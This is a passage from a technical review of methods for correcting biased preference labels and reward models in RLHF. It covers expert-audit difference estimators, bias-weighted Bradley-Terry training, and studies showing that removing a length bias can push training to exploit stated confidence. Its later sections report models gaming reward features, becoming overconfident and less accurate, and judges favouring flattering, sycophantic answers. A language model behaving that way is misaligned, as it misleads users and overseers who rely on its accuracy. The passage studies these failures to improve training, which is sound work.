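Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Suppose that raters check 10,000 answers and report factual errors in 8% of them. Experts then check 400 answers chosen at random, with these results:

| | Experts find an error | Experts find no error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters report an error | 20 | 8 |
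| Raters report no error | 56 | 316 |

In this subset, raters reported errors in 28 answers (7%) and experts found them in 76 (19%). Adding this difference of 12 percentage points to the 8% error rate that raters reported across all 10,000 answers gives a corrected rate of 20%.

The 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points. The experts' 400 labels alone would give an estimate of 19% with almost the same margin. The 10,000 rater labels add very little because raters missed most of the errors. The method can remove bias from poor labels, but it can't make them informative. If raters had missed only 16 of the 76 errors and raised 4 false alarms, the margin would have been about 2.3 points.

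The checked answers must be a random sample of the full set, or the calculation must account for each answer's chance of being selected. If experts had checked only the 28 answers that raters flagged, they would have found 8 false alarms and no missed errors. The mean difference would have been −29 points, giving a corrected error rate of −21%, which is impossible. A sample limited to answers on which raters disagreed would also mislead, because it would leave out errors that all the raters missed.

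Different groups of answers may need different corrections. In Hosking and colleagues' figures, researchers and crowdworkers differed on the rate of factual errors by about 22 percentage points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones. Applying the same correction to both would leave cautious models looking worse than they are relative to assertive ones. To compare two models fairly, experts need to check a random sample of answers from each.

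The formula also corrects only the average. It doesn't show which of the other 9,600 answers contain errors, so a developer can use it to correct an evaluation score but not the individual labels that train a reward model. And if the experts share the raters' bias, the corrected average will include it.

### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for bias in individual choices. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an added parameter, β, which represents how reliably a rater chooses the answer with the higher reward:

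P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When β is 0, raters choose at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers normally use one value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, call that probability *D*, and set

β = σ(*k* × (θ − *D*))

The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so β is about 0.95 for a choice with *D* = 0.3 and about 0.05 for one with *D* = 0.5.

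The judge assesses both the question and the answer the rater chose. A question may lead most people into a mistake, but a rater who avoids it provides a useful label. In a small test, a β based only on the question worked no better than a constant β.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to reveal biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, covered 29 kinds of bias. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated raters who usually chose the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the language model Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral 7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

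| Biased choices per correct choice | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better than a β of 1. A fixed value below 1 stretches the reward model's scores without changing their order. With three biased choices for every correct one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 points higher than the right one if β is 1, and 2.2 points higher if β is 0.5. Changing the order requires giving biased choices a lower β than correct ones. If the three biased choices have a β of 0.05 and the correct one has 0.95, the right answer scores about 2.5 points higher.

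The method's main limit is that a small positive β weakens a wrong label's effect on the scores but doesn't reverse it. If all four raters choose the answer with the wrong date, no positive β can make the reward model learn the right order from those choices, so it would have to learn it from other examples.

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers can correct a wrong label. Liu and colleagues swapped the answers in pairs that had failed their checks and added those pairs to the training data. Their largest reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. But when the judge is wrong, swapping does more harm than weakening the label, because it makes a correct label wrong. A rater biased toward confident answers may still choose the better answer, so evidence of bias alone doesn't justify a swap.

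How well adjusting β works depends on how accurately the judge identifies the bias. The adjustment raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. Before training, Horter and colleagues also checked 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed the judge's scores for the kinds it consistently got backwards. This correction would be harder to make in ordinary preference data, where nobody knows which bias might affect each comparison.

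The test questions also made the judge's task unusually direct. One answer was always correct and the other biased, so identifying the biased answer was enough to determine which should win. The judge did this correctly on 82.2% of all the questions. A developer could simply use such a judge's choices as labels, but the experiments don't compare β adjustment with this simpler method. They also include no choices by real raters, and the biases are mostly errors of reasoning rather than of noticing or reading.

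A judge that shares the raters' bias could make the error worse. Suppose three raters choose a confident answer with the wrong date and one chooses the correct answer. The judge also favours the confident answer, so it gives the three wrong choices a β of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05. The best-fitting reward model then scores the wrong answer almost 5 points higher, compared with 1.1 points without the adjustment. The risk is realistic because language models acting as judges have favoured flattering answers more often than people do.

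Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which stated preferences are genuine risks paternalism, but they reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychology show that people reason badly. This defence is reasonable for questions with a right answer, but weaker when a rater noticed the wrong date and decided that a clear explanation mattered more.

### When fixing one bias strengthens another

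Even a successful adjustment for one feature may lead training to exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens after a developer removes a reward model's preference for a feature such as length. In the basic method, the developer uses a set of test answers to estimate how strongly the reward depends on the feature, then subtracts that effect:

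corrected reward = original reward − *g* × feature

Here *g* is the feature's coefficient in a regression that includes the other measured features. Repeating the regression on the same test answers will always give a coefficient of zero, so the correction appears to have worked. But as the language model trains on the corrected reward, it starts to write different answers, for which the correction may no longer be right.

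Correcting one bias can enlarge another. Suppose a reward model rewards length and confidence equally, and the language model's longer answers tend to sound less confident because hedges add words. If the correlation is −0.5, the standard formula for this kind of training implies that length and confidence might each rise by half a standard deviation. After the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by one standard deviation and length falls by half a standard deviation. If length and confidence had been uncorrelated in the language model's answers, removing the reward for length would not have affected confidence.

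Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by what happens to the trained model's answers:

| True quality, compared with training on the uncorrected reward | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success, but with a new side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

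Overcorrection includes the case where length or confidence was partly a sign of quality. A smaller correction may help if the developer subtracted too much, but changing the size of the correction generally won't solve the problem if the feature carried information about quality.

A proof shows that no score calculated only from the original test answers can distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if someone knows the true quality of every answer. The proof describes four starting language models that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, but training leads to a different result for each. This shows that a good test score can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often corrections fail in practice.

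A second theorem is that a developer can tell the results apart by comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the categories depend on changes in quality and other features. Measuring those changes is difficult, because the developer needs a reliable measure of quality and a list of the features that might change.

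Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B with one of the reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer and trained four models at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in word fragments | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
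| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The reason is less clear. Training may have shifted from rewarding length to rewarding confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues argue. But a strong length penalty may also have made the model worse at answering questions without the model finding a new way to raise its reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested only one small language model and one reward model, and they chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias.

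They also tested a published method that corrects rewards for length. With answers to different prompts pooled, it reduced the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than their original preference. On a set of maths problems, the corrected rewards favoured longer answers. When the researchers used these rewards to select answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

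Answer length may also be connected with sycophancy. In 14,375 answers by eight language models about personal disputes, those that supported the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A reward for brevity could in principle favour agreement with the user, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Most of these methods may still work, since the lack of evidence doesn't show that they fail. In five cases, true quality fell in at least one reported setting, and in two of those the decline appeared only in the researchers' own tests.

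Developers should test a correction on answers from at least two different starting models, either after a short period of training or after using the reward model to pick the best of several answers. They should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and whether the correction changed the overall size of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes a language model move further from its starting point during training.

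These checks can find substitution only among measured features. They also need a measure of quality that doesn't repeat the original bias. The trivia questions had known answers, so confident but wrong replies could be identified without relying on raters' judgment. For open-ended answers, developers would need careful expert checks or planted errors, because the original raters might approve mistakes that the correction introduced.
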